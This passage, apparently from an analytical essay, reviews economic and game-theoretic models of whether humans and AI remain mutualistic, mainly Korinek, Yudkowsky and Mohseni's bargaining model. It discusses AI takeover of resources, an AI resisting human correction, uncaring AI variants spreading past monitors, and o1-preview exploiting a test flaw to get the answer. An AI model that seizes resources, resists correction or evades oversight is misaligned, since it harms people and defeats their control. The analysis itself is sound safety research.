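With 200 machines, for instance, people and machines together do 100 + 800 = 900 units of work, which yields √(100 × 900) = 300 units of output. The machines use 200, which leaves 100 for the people.

The first 67 machines produce more than they use, and people gain the difference, but each machine after that uses more than it adds. Total output rises throughout the table, so people can't tell from economic growth alone whether they are gaining.

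Korinek calls the machines symbiotic when people can have more with them than without them. In the example, people are better off than they would be without machines as long as there are fewer than 200 of them. But there would be 400 machines without people, so the relationship isn't mutualistic. People benefit only as long as something keeps the machines from multiplying.

Machines also have to be quite good before they help at all. Write *s*ₕ and *s*ₘ for what a person and a machine each need to keep going. Machines enlarge what people can have only if

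(1 − α) *A*ₘ/*s*ₘ > *A*ₕ/*s*ₕ.

If α is ½, a machine that uses the same resources as a person must do more than twice as much work to leave people with more. On land that already supports 100 people, the average person produces 1 unit, but one more person would add only half a unit. A machine that does the work of two people would add 1 unit, which is exactly what it uses. A machine that does 50% more work than a person would add only three quarters of a unit, leaving people with less.

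### Who owns the land

According to Korinek, command over *T* decides which row of the table an economy ends up in. In the row with 67 machines, people own all the land and collect half of the 200 units of output, or 100, as rent. The other half pays for 400 units of work at 0.25 each. A machine earns 1 and spends it all on upkeep, so it could be somebody's property or, as Korinek puts it, "emancipated but broke". A person earns 0.25 by working, a quarter of what she needs to live, and gets the other 0.75 in rent. Before there were machines, her work paid 0.5.

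Machines might acquire land by being more productive or more patient savers than people, or by trickery or force. If people's share of the land fell below five-ninths, their population would be smaller than if nobody had built a machine. If they lost all of it, they would die out. A machine can keep going when a unit of work pays 0.25 and a person can't, much as the alga with the lower *R*\* could live on a nutrient level that starved the other. Unlike algae, people can own the resource, which gives them some protection.

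With better machines, people who owned the land could have far more than before, but they would be far more helpless if they stopped owning it. If each machine did the work of ten people, the land could support 278 people who owned all of it, but human work would pay only 0.1.

Korinek calls the struggle over *T* a Malthusian race, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until food runs short. He concludes that if machines keep improving, human wages and numbers will both fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. Machines might never gain property rights. They might have no use for the scarce things that people's goods are made from, in which case there is no shared dependence on a limiting resource. Or they might need something that only human labour can supply, which is mutual dependence. He also argues that an economy doesn't need people as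 customers, since machines could produce for other machines.

The model assumes that people multiply until they are just getting by, which hasn't been true of rich countries for a long time. The result is similar if the population instead stays at 100 and people own everything. They do best with 75 machines, which leave each person with 1.25 units instead of 1, and there is still a number of machines beyond which people lose. The assumption that machine numbers grow by themselves is harder to accept, at least for now. Korinek points to large technology companies as an early example, because they spend huge sums on improving themselves and their shareholders have little control. But people still own these companies and can sell their shares. Today, owners add machines when they expect to profit, which isn't quite the same as machines multiplying whenever they can cover their upkeep.

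### The doctor and the engineer

The economist Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do what it is best at relative to the other things it could do.

Suppose an AI can use a given amount of computing power to do either an hour of a doctor's work worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor's hour is worth $200. Using the AI for a medical appointment would give up $1,000, even though it is more productive than the human doctor. Society gets the most, $2,200 in total, by giving the engineering to the AI and the appointment to the human. Smith argues that cheaper computing wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more uses for computing and somebody would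 still have to choose among them.

This works because computing power limits AI but not people. The doctor's brain uses no chips, so getting rid of her would free none for engineering. Smith grants that energy is different, because people and computers both need it. If AI became valuable enough, its owners might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or food. He thinks something like this happened to horses, which lost out to motor vehicles in the competition for city land and human attention. As a human example, he notes that growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

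Extending his example shows when energy would become a problem. Suppose that feeding, housing and warming the doctor for that hour takes a tenth as much energy as the AI's hour of engineering. If chips cost almost nothing, an AI company could pay nearly $2,000 for the energy behind an hour of engineering. At that rate, it could pay nearly $200 for the energy that keeps the doctor alive, which is about everything she earns. If the chips cost $1,900 an hour, the company could pay at most $100 for its energy and $10 for hers, and she would easily outbid it.

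Scarce chips therefore protect people in a way that scarce energy doesn't. Smith expects chips to stay scarce, citing a rule of thumb that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. This seems reasonable while people build the factories, but an AI population that built its own might end the chip shortage before it ran short of energy. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he put more weight on the danger that AI might "gobble up all the land and energy", and he now sees his argument as a case for some limit on data centres.

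### Work that doesn't pay enough to live on

Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but not how much the job pays. Asked whether the principle would keep people employed, economist Anton Korinek replied that it predicts gains from trade, but not that they will be large enough for both sides to make a living (Pethokoukis, 2022, *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*). According to a comment quoted in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, if AI can produce more from the resources that keep a person alive than the person can, whoever controls those resources would do better to spend them on AI.

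In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) adds land to a standard equation for output to model the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in every kind of work. If AI multiplies workers and equipment but not land, each worker eventually produces less, so wages fall. In the past, wages too low to live on reduced the population, and the shortage of workers then raised wages again. AI would prevent that recovery, because machines would fill the shortage and keep working for any pay that covered their running costs.

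New technology could hold wages up for a long time by getting more out of the same land, but Barnett doubts that it can do so forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. The 30,000-year calculation gives almost no support to the 20-year figure, which depends on the possibility that AI workers multiply much faster than railways and factories, leaving each worker with too little to work with.

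Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion by assuming that there is no scarce input like land. In his model, a worker's wage settles at the value of the computing power that could do the same work. Output rises in proportion to computing power and labour, so another data centre doesn't make an hour of human work less productive. Whether wages hold up or collapse thus depends mostly on whether the economy is limited by something that neither people nor machines can make more of. Power lines or copper could easily be that limit over 20 years, and some such limit would be hard to avoid over thousands of years.

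Low wages needn't mean poverty if people have other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much richer through investments, property and government payments. Their example is Qatar, where migrants do most of the work and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of more than $5,700 a month. Their company is trying to automate work, so they have an interest in this prediction being true.

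Those citizens resemble the people in the row with 67 machines, who own all the land and get three-quarters of their income from it. The paper argues that governments will share the wealth, because rich people have never managed to abolish taxes and welfare. But the rich have always lived among voters, workers and soldiers they needed. Qatar's citizens get their pensions because the migrants don't control the oil. The comparison with Qatar is reassuring only if AI systems never control whatever takes the place of oil.

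### Would AI trade with us?

Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks ants could do useful work for humans at a low price. *We don't trade with ants* responds to the common argument that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 as sugar, and that a colony might work for $5. Meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in about three weeks, or 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than that, so the colony could keep the floor clean for far less than a human cleaner would charge. Ants could also clean pipes or mend cracks that people can't reach.

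Grace thinks we don't hire ants because we can't talk to them. We can't tell a colony what we want or promise to pay for it, and the ants couldn't keep their side of a bargain. Even a very simple message, such as telling ants they would get a plate of honey in the garden if they left the house, would benefit both sides. AI and people can talk, so the main obstacle would not apply to them.

She admits that the comparison also fails in a less comforting way. Ants can do many things that people can't, but an advanced AI might eventually do everything people can. Suppose the ants can still talk, but someone invents a tiny cleaning robot that costs $1 a day to run. Nobody will pay the ants more than $1 a day to clean the floor, and their sugar costs $3 a day. This is Korinek's point about wages, applied to ants.

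Talking may not be enough to secure fair terms either. A commenter in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a LessWrong discussion, asks how dogs could own property without people cheating them out of all of it, even though we communicate with dogs fairly well. A bargain like the honey in the garden also depends on a threat, because the ants accept it partly to avoid poison. They would die without a deal, so they gain by agreeing, even if they would have been better off had nobody built a house on their nest. Grace gives a good reason to expect AI to bargain with people while they can do something it wants, but less reason to expect the terms to be good.

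### A gap for the Earth

An AI population that outgrew the Earth could find far more energy and material in space. Some people who want AI development to go faster conclude that it would leave the Earth alone, because the Earth is such a small part of what is available. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes this in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than all of humanity, that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. It would have to leave a gap in them for enough sunlight to reach the Earth to keep it alive.

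The gap would cost very little. The Earth is a disc of radius *r* = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres at a distance of *d* = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of that radius. The Earth therefore receives

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the light. Yudkowsky compares this with the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune is $77. Arnault could send you $77 without noticing, but he won't do it just because he is rich. He would need some reason to want you to have it.

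Yudkowsky also argues that people could not count on buying the sunlight. Comparative advantage implies that two parties do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but a strong party can also take what the weak one has. European settlers took Native Americans' land instead of leaving it to them and trading, and the land was often worth more to the settlers than the trade. To buy sunlight, people would have to use it to produce something the AI valued more than what the AI could make with the same light.

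He also argues that the size of the solar system would not decide whether people survive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food takes much more, since crops capture only a percent or so of the light that falls on them, but an AI that wanted people to live could provide enough light even in a much smaller solar system. An AI that didn't care about them would have no reason to leave them any sunlight, however large the solar system was.

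I think he wins this exchange, as far as it goes: being cheap to spare isn't a reason to be spared.

 

So the argument from size alone fails. Size still matters if an AI cares slightly about people, because it determines whether that care is enough.

### Reasons to leave the gap

Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion make that reply, and cite AI researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who think a superintelligence might well care a little about what happens to people. One commenter offers a more favorable comparison. Suppose you owned a company that earned $77 a year, and Arnault took it over and built it into a business that earned $170 billion. If you asked him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you don't starve, he might well agree, since you would be asking to keep something you already had.

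Another commenter imagines an AI that gives a trillionth of its concern to weak creatures that happen to exist. If it also gave them a trillionth of its resources, that would be like Arnault giving 17 cents, which is too little to cover the Earth's share of sunlight. The AI would have to control the light of about 450 stars like the Sun before a trillionth of that light matched the Earth's share.

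The true figure may also be higher than $77. The gap has to follow the Earth around its orbit, and a permanent gap along the whole orbit would let through about *r*/*d*, or 4 × 10⁻⁵, of the light. The same fraction of Arnault's wealth is $7 million. The collectors would give off heat as well, so the Earth might need a shield. But an AI that could reach other galaxies would have so many more resources that even the permanent gap and the shield would take up a trivial share of them.

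An AI that cares a little about people could also harm them. An AI with a trace of kindness might have a trace of cruelty too, or might care about some distorted version of people that takes fewer resources to produce than real people do. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted people to live would spare them, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build one. The dispute is about whether a small amount of alignment is likely to arise without anyone knowing how to produce it.

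Other people expect an AI to stop wanting more resources at some point. Yudkowsky disagrees, citing a hacking test that OpenAI gave its o1-preview model in 2024. The computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. Yudkowsky thinks training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent in this way.

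A commenter answers with HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. Its designers trained it only to win, so once it is sure to win, it doesn't try to win quickly. HexHex slows down because its task is nearly done, which is consistent with the OpenAI model continuing because its task wasn't finished. An AI with a goal it can finish might therefore leave most of the Sun's light alone.

Yudkowsky's better argument is that companies make less money from an AI whose goals need only a few gigawatts than from one whose goals have no limit, so some company will build the second kind. One such AI is enough to use up the sunlight, just as one herder who keeps adding cows is enough to ruin a shared pasture. Modest goals protect people only if every powerful AI has them, or if the AIs that have them can restrain the rest.

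One commenter points out that some countries have almost no army and their neighbours still don't invade, because trade usually leaves them better off than war would. An AI that grew up under existing laws might likewise find it easier to get rich by making contracts than by breaking them. Others reply that a superintelligence might have weapons that could kill everyone before anybody fought back, so it would lose almost nothing in a war. They also suspect that AI systems that produced everything would eventually agree to stop paying people who produced nothing. Both sides accept that an AI would weigh a deal against a fight, but they disagree about how much it would lose by fighting. Even the prospect of heavy losses would only guarantee people some deal, which could be a small one, just as the stronger neighbour at the well had a reason to offer four litres but not ten.

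An AI that needed nothing from people would at least have no reason to force them to work, whereas slaveholders and Russian landlords held people captive because they needed their labour. But the AI might still want the land that people live on. It would have no reason to harm people for the sake of it, but it would lose nothing by taking what they need, so it would be harmless only if it had no use for the resources people use.

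### Living in different places

Putting people and AI in different places might bring that about. Two of Gause's *Paramecium* species lived together because they fed in different parts of the tube, and an AI population in space could leave the Earth's land and rivers alone. A very large population of computers would need to be off the Earth anyway, because the planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 60 times the energy humanity now uses, would warm it by roughly 0.7°C.

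An AI population far from the Earth could still compete with people for sunlight. Its collectors near the Sun could block the Earth's light, just as a village upstream can take all of a river's water before it reaches the village downstream. To avoid this, the AI would have to use only light that would otherwise miss the Earth. Nearly all sunlight misses the Earth, so the division would be easy to make, but something would still have to ensure that the AI kept to it.

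To reach space, the AI would first need mines, chip factories, power stations and launch sites on Earth, and it would compete with people for energy and land while building them. Their needs would therefore overlap most early on, when sparing people would take a much larger share of the AI's income than it would later. A fast-growing AI population might do most of its damage to people's living standards in the decades before it could expand into space.

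Even an AI that had moved away from Earth might not want to leave people alone. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might compete with the first for the rest of the solar system. Hobbes called this kind of distrust "diffidence", and it can arise without any shortage on Earth. The AI could guard against a rival by monitoring what people built and limiting their computers. This would take more resources than leaving a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth. People would survive, but they would no longer control their planet.

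## Does mutual need still protect people when AI is far more capable?

Unlike Yudkowsky's imagined superintelligence, an AI that still needed people would have a reason to treat them well. How much this protects people depends on what the AI needs from them and how hard it can bargain. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni works this out by testing the hope that people and AI will stay good partners after AI becomes far more capable than they are, even if it doesn't care about them.

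Some people think AI will keep needing humans. In Smith's example, a doctor keeps her job because the computing power has better uses. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gives a different reason in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he says people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and care little about machines. That may well mean people will keep wanting what other people offer, but it gives an AI with its own goals no reason to want it.

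Others expect AI to stay subordinate however capable it becomes. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun says even if AI systems are better at research than we are, "we will still be their boss". The Decoder reported his earlier view that humans will stay in charge because they have a drive to dominate, while nobody designs AI to fight over the same resources. But one species can starve another without a drive to dominate, as *P. aurelia* did to *P. caudatum*.

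A third hope is that law will protect people. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that someone choosing a country to retire to should worry less about the neighbours' values than about whether they respect property. He thinks people should choose their robots the same way. If robots used the same law to settle disputes with each other and with people, people could live on "retirement income" from what they owned, long after their work had lost its value. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* proposes a recent version called conditional mutualism under governance.

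### What a bargain guarantees

Economists often model bargaining with a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each side compares a possible deal with its disagreement point, and the two settle on the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. If one side is more patient, acts faster or can commit itself more firmly, its gain counts for more. Mohseni writes the quantity to maximise as

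(*u*_H − *d*_H)^(1−*p*) (*u*_A − *d*_A)^*p*

where *u*_H and *u*_A are what people and the AI get from the deal, *d*_H and *d*_A are their disagreement points, and *p* is the AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1.

This formula does not include the no-interaction baseline, so people may have to accept a deal worse than what they had before AI, like the owner of the ten-litre well. An AI can also get better terms by making refusal worse for people. If it could outbid them for land and energy whenever talks failed, they would settle for less.

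To compare the two benchmarks, Mohseni divides one unit of resources between people, who get a share *x*, and the AI, which gets the rest. The payoff to people is

*u*_H = 1 − *e*^(−*sx*)

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, *s* was 1 and people had everything, so their baseline *b*_H was 1 − *e*^(−1), or 0.63. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive. People then need a share of only 0.2 to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. Mohseni calls this share *x*_h.

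The AI produces κ(1 − *x*) towards its own goal, where κ is its capability. It can do this only if people get at least *x̄*, the share that keeps human workers and institutions going. Otherwise, it produces the fraction θ of that amount, where θ is its independence. Its payoff is

*u*_A = (1 − α) × (its output) + α*u*_H

with α measuring its alignment from 0 to 1. Mohseni makes no claim about what an AI feels or thinks. Its goal is whatever it reliably acts to bring about.

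If bargaining fails, people lose a fraction δ of their baseline, and the AI gets what it could produce alone with all the resources.

### How much would an uncaring AI pay?

When α is 0, the AI gives people resources only to keep their help. Let *x̄* be 0.1. An AI with an independence of 0.5 can produce 0.5κ alone or κ(1 − *x*) with people, so it gains from any deal that costs it less than half the resources. People need more than 0.2, which leaves plenty of room for a deal that benefits both. An AI with an independence of 0.85 would give up at most 0.15, which is worth only 0.53 to people. In general, both sides can do better than their baselines only if

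θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*_h).

With these numbers, independence has to be below 0.8.

Capability cancels out of this condition because it multiplies what the AI can make with people and what it can make alone by the same amount. An AI a million times more capable that still relied on people for half its output would be willing to give up the same share. So, despite the paper's title, a gap in capability doesn't end the exchange unless the AI also becomes more independent or bargains harder.

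People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. The table uses Nash's formula with δ = 0.5, so people get 0.32 if bargaining fails.

| Independence θ | AI's bargaining power *p* | People's share | People's payoff (baseline 0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | close to 1 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

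In the last row, the AI pays people just enough to keep them working. Although it depends on them for half of what it produces, they are much worse off than before AI. If people would lose only a fifth of their baseline by refusing the deal, instead of half, they could hold out for 0.51, which is still below the baseline of 0.63.

Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A deal good for both sides was possible without any alignment in 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities, but they show that bargaining power often matters even when the AI needs people quite a lot.

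People have one other form of leverage, the damage they could do. If a conflict would destroy a fraction γ of the AI's potential output, the AI would give people up to 1 − θ + γ to avoid one. A fully independent AI would therefore leave people as well off as before only if they could destroy more than a fifth of its output. If they can destroy 30% now, and the AI becomes ten times as capable while the damage they can do stays the same, they could destroy only 3%. In any case, the AI would be better off without people, so the result would be a truce, not mutualism.

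*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more hopeful, arguing from examples in nature that agents with conflicting goals usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. But this claim is about cases where both agents are powerful. That condition, like Hobbes's rough equality, would no longer hold if AI became much stronger than people.

### Rival bidders and replaceable suppliers

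Competition among AIs could improve the terms for people. In one version of the model, several AIs compete for people's help and only one can have it. The winner produces 1 − *x* for each unit of capability, and the losers produce θ. They outbid each other until winning is no better than losing, which happens when *x* = 1 − θ.

At an independence of 0.5, people would get half the resources and a payoff of 0.92, well above anything in the table. At 0.9, they would get a tenth of the resources and a payoff of 0.39. Competition can get people the full value of their help but can't raise that value. Copies of one model, or several models from one company, might also agree not to bid against each other.

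Competition among people, by contrast, lowers what they get. Suppose two groups can supply the same thing, and each gets 0.32 if it makes no deal. If one asks for 0.60, the other can win the AI's business by asking for 0.50, and they keep undercutting each other until both ask for 0.32. This happens even if the AI can produce nothing without people, because it needs only one of the groups and either will do.

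Being needed protects people only if they control a *chokepoint*, something the AI can't get from anyone else. A group of suppliers can create one by bargaining together, as workers do in a union. If they don't, an AI that depends on millions of people for repairs might pay each of them very little.

Mohseni illustrates this with an elite, 5% of the population, that controls something AI needs, such as computing. Even if the AI doesn't care about people, the elite stays above its baseline until independence reaches 0.92. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above its baseline when independence is only 0.5. Much of this difference comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If they matched the elite in both respects, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The assumption is reasonable for people who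 are easy to replace, but the exact figures mean little. If a few companies controlled the resource, most people would depend on how those companies chose to treat them.

### An AI that needs nobody

When the AI's independence is 1, whatever people get reduces its own output. People then stay above their baseline only if they can threaten the AI or it cares about them.

Giving people the share *x*_h costs the AI κ*x*_h of output, which counts in its payoff with a weight of 1 − α. In return, people get *b*_H, which counts with a weight of α. The AI does no worse than it would by giving nothing if

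α ≥ κ*x*_h / (κ*x*_h + *b*_H).

When κ is 10, for example, the gift reduces output by 2 units and is worth 0.63 to people. At an alignment of 0.76, the weighted loss and benefit are about equal, since 0.24 × 2 and 0.76 × 0.63 are both about 0.48.

No bargaining rule could work with less alignment than this. An AI with all the bargaining power chooses the share itself and stops giving once it would rather keep the next bit, so it needs somewhat more alignment for the share to reach 0.2.

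| Capability κ | Least alignment under any rule | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These numbers are easy to misread because, as Mohseni warns, α depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs. An AI with a capability of 100 and an alignment of 0.97 makes practically the same choices as one with a capability of 1 and an alignment of 0.24. In every row, the AI has to value people's old standard of living at least as much as what it could do with a fifth of the world's resources. That is a demanding condition for an AI that cares only slightly about people, but it may be less demanding than "97% aligned" suggests.

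Developers may also train the AI to value a measure of human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are, that only partly follows how well off they are. If the measure moves only half as much as people's actual payoff, an alignment of 0.97 works like one of 0.94, which would no longer be enough at a capability of 100.

### A promise the AI could break

People might try to stop AI development while they still have leverage. Suppose they have the deal in the second row of the first table, where their payoff is 0.70 and an AI with a capability of 1 produces 0.76. If further development raised the AI's capability to 10 and people then got a quarter of the resources, their payoff would be 0.71 and the AI would produce 7.5, so both would be better off.

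But once development has gone ahead, the AI might also bargain harder. It could cut people's share to a tenth, leaving them with 0.39, and produce 9. If people expect this, they will halt development, and the AI will stay at 0.76. The AI would gain a lot if people believed a promise of a quarter share, but it can't make them believe it.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain some wars. A declining state may attack a rising rival now because it can't trust the rival to keep today's terms later.

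An AI that cared enough about people wouldn't need to promise, but moderate care can make the problem worse. Mohseni worked through an example with many values for the AI's later independence and bargaining power. People halted development that could have benefited both sides in 65% of cases with no alignment, 86% with an alignment of 0.8, and none with 0.998 or more. At 0.8, the AI gives people everything in the first period, so they have more to lose when it becomes powerful.

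In this model, people decide together whether to halt. In reality, a company or country that stops may fall behind its rivals, as Kulveit and colleagues worry. People might therefore fail to halt even when they can see that the later terms will be bad. A binding promise would help in either case, but the AI may be able to outwit whoever enforces it.

### Which AIs spread?

AI systems come in many versions, which developers copy, change and retire. Versions that keep more resources may be able to make more copies of themselves. Suppose a caring variant leaves people a share *x*_a of 0.2 and keeps 0.8. An uncaring variant leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability *q* and take a fraction σ of its resources. On average it keeps 1 − σ*q*, so uncaring variants spread if

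σ*q* < *x*_a.

If monitors catch 30% of uncaring variants and take half of what each caught variant has, the expected sanction is 0.15, and an uncaring variant keeps 0.85 on average. If variants multiply in proportion to what they keep, the ratio of uncaring to caring variants grows by about 6% each round. Starting from one in a hundred, uncaring variants would make up half the population after about 76 rounds. If monitors caught half of the uncaring variants, the expected sanction would be 0.25 and uncaring variants would die out.

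Keeping uncaring variants from spreading in a population of AIs is much the same problem that legumes face with rhizobia that fix no nitrogen. It gets harder as the AIs become more generous, and a population that left people 0.4 instead of 0.2 would need sanctions twice as large.

AI systems may also do the monitoring. If so, uncaring variants become harder to catch as they spread among the monitors. Suppose a wholly caring population would catch 80% of uncaring variants and take half the resources of those it caught. The tipping point is then 1 − 0.2/0.4, or half the population. Uncaring variants die out if they start below that share and take over if they start above it.

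One very caring AI can't make up for the others either. Suppose two AIs with a capability of 10 each control half the resources, one with an alignment of 0.95 and the other with 0.80. The more caring one gives people 0.45 and keeps 0.05. The other also cares about people, but they are now doing so well that it prefers to keep all of its 0.50. It then grows ten times as fast as the more caring one, until it controls nearly everything. By then it gives people a share of only about 0.14, worth 0.50.

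All of this assumes that AIs spread according to how much they keep. Today, models spread because companies deploy them and customers pay for them, which is closer to selective breeding than to microbes competing in a tube. Companies also have a strong sanction, since they can retire a model that behaves badly. But they select models that customers will pay for, and an AI that serves its customers well may leave nothing for anyone else. In *MemeEconomy*, the agents chose harmful memes more often when they were advising a client.

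### Does independence grow with capability?

Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. He doesn't derive this from the model. He names two developments that would reduce this need: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Altman expects something like the second. He imagines people making the first million humanoid robots, which would then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chip factories and data centres.

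So far, AI's capability has grown much faster than its independence from people. If Lee is right about the last 1% of physical work, an AI could be far more capable than people for decades and still produce almost nothing without them. During that time, Mohseni's condition for a good exchange would hold.

However, the model treats the human population as a single supplier, which makes low independence look safer than it is. Cotra imagines an AI that would eventually fail without a thousand people with cameras and earpieces, so its independence is low. But feeding and housing a thousand people takes almost no resources, so *x̄* is close to zero. An AI with strong bargaining power would then give people only what they would get without a deal, and most of them would have nothing to offer it. Mutual need protects people in general only when the AI needs a large part of the population and can't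 easily replace them.

People might also stay necessary because new kinds of work keep appearing. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith points out that nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950, and that people do a much wider variety of tasks now than when nearly everyone farmed. Mohseni accepts that if new kinds of work kept appearing, AI might not stop depending on people.

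Two analyses from 2026 give reasons to doubt that new work would be enough. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that AI may take over a step where people have the comparative advantage if it also does the neighbouring steps. Suppose a person can do the middle step of a job in 5 minutes, while using the AI for it takes the equivalent of 6. If the person does it, someone first has to spend 3 minutes checking the AI's work on the previous step. If the AI does every step, one check at the end is enough. Giving the AI the middle step therefore adds one minute of work but saves three minutes of checking.

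*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people's advantage shrinks to physical work and work whose quality is hard to measure. People can still check what AI produces and decide what it should aim for, but once AI learns to measure the quality of a kind of work, it can do that work too. Checking is therefore unlikely to protect people in the long term, although it could for a while where mistakes are expensive.

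New jobs also have to pay enough, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that nothing guarantees they will. In Mohseni's model, both sides can gain only if people increase what AI can produce by more than the share of the resources they need, which is a fifth in the example. If people added only 2%, they would still have a comparative advantage, but an AI that didn't care about them would give up at most 2% of the resources to keep their help.

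### Can an AI have enough?

The alignment an independent AI needs rises towards 1 only if its goals are insatiable, which in Mohseni's sense means that extra resources become ever more valuable to it, relative to their value to people, as it becomes more capable. When he included this assumption in his calculations, 42% of the parameter combinations required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999, compared with none when he left it out. Even without insatiable goals, an AI with high independence and strong bargaining power typically needed an alignment of about 0.5.

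The usual objection is that, with growth, supporting people will take only a small share of resources. Suppose AI capability rises from 10 to 100, but people can also produce ten times as much from the same resources, so *s* rises from 5 to 50. People then need only a 0.02 share to match their baseline, and the minimum alignment that could work stays at 0.76 instead of rising to 0.97.

Mohseni accepts this calculation but replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, while an open-ended goal can use any amount of resources. This reply is good for the very long run but weaker while technology is still quickly reducing what a comfortable life requires. He also agrees that an AI that wanted nothing people had could leave them alone at their old standard of living. People would then be no worse off, although they wouldn't be the AI's partners.

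In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that AIs with a lawful way to pursue their goals would have less reason to rebel or steal. Barnett also argues that people who care only about consumption are easy to satisfy, so an AI with limited goals has little reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, but adds that if people also want to be able to correct the AI, it has a reason to resist even if its goals are limited.

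If nothing people could buy would make up for losing all control, an AI with full bargaining power leaves them above their baseline only if

α ≥ ρ*g* / (ρ*g* + *c*)

where *c* is how much people value control relative to consumption, *g* is how fully the AI achieves its goal, and ρ is the chance that people with full control would correct it. If *c* is 0.3 and *g* is 0.8, the AI needs an alignment of 0.57 when ρ is 0.5, and 0.73 when ρ is 1. The more likely people are to use their control, the more an AI has to care about them before it will accept it. This requirement doesn't grow with capability, so it would remain even if cheap robots made everyone rich.

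### Many AIs under one law

Most of Mohseni's results treat all AI systems as one party. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, do the same when they model a conflict between people and AI. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If one attacks a peaceful partner, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a third of what they would have had if neither had attacked.

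Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, so that both sides can profit from repeated trade. If continued trade made peace worth 6,000 to each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, though each would still want to attack if it expected the other to. Mohseni replies that the gains from trade disappear as AI stops needing people. Peace would then be worth 3,000 again. Salib and Goldstein largely avoid this objection by setting aside AIs so powerful that they "may simply not need anything from humans". They think comparative advantage could keep AIs trading with people until long after AI has surpassed them.

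*Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines whether a law could protect people after trade with them has become worthless. At first glance, a stronger party would take people's property whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more than anything people could produce with it. Once people produced very little, only the cost of stealing would protect them.

In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger guive thinks that taking people's property would do a lot of damage if there were many AIs. If some AIs did it, the others would fear being next and would stop working and investing. He compares people to Alaskans. The other American states could change the constitution and seize Alaska's wealth, roughly a trillion dollars, and would easily win a war over it. He thinks they don't mainly because no one would feel their own property was safe afterwards.

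This argument for law is stronger than Mohseni's replies allow. He expects the damage people can do to shrink compared with what AI can produce. But a collapse of trust among AIs would do more damage as their economy grew, so the loss could stay above a fifth of their output even when people were powerless. Mohseni also says once people have lost their leverage, a law can bind an AI only if another AI that cares about people enforces it, or if the constraint is built in. But on guive's account, an AI might protect people's property only to keep its own safe.

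He admits that the argument fails if one AI dominates, if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property rights, or if they agree that only AIs can own things. He puts the chance that AI will rapidly improve its own software at 5 to 10%, and expects AIs to have trouble trusting each other, as people do. But a million copies of one model might act as one party. Salib and Goldstein think this is plausible for the first AI with general human-level ability, if its copies share goals and can coordinate.

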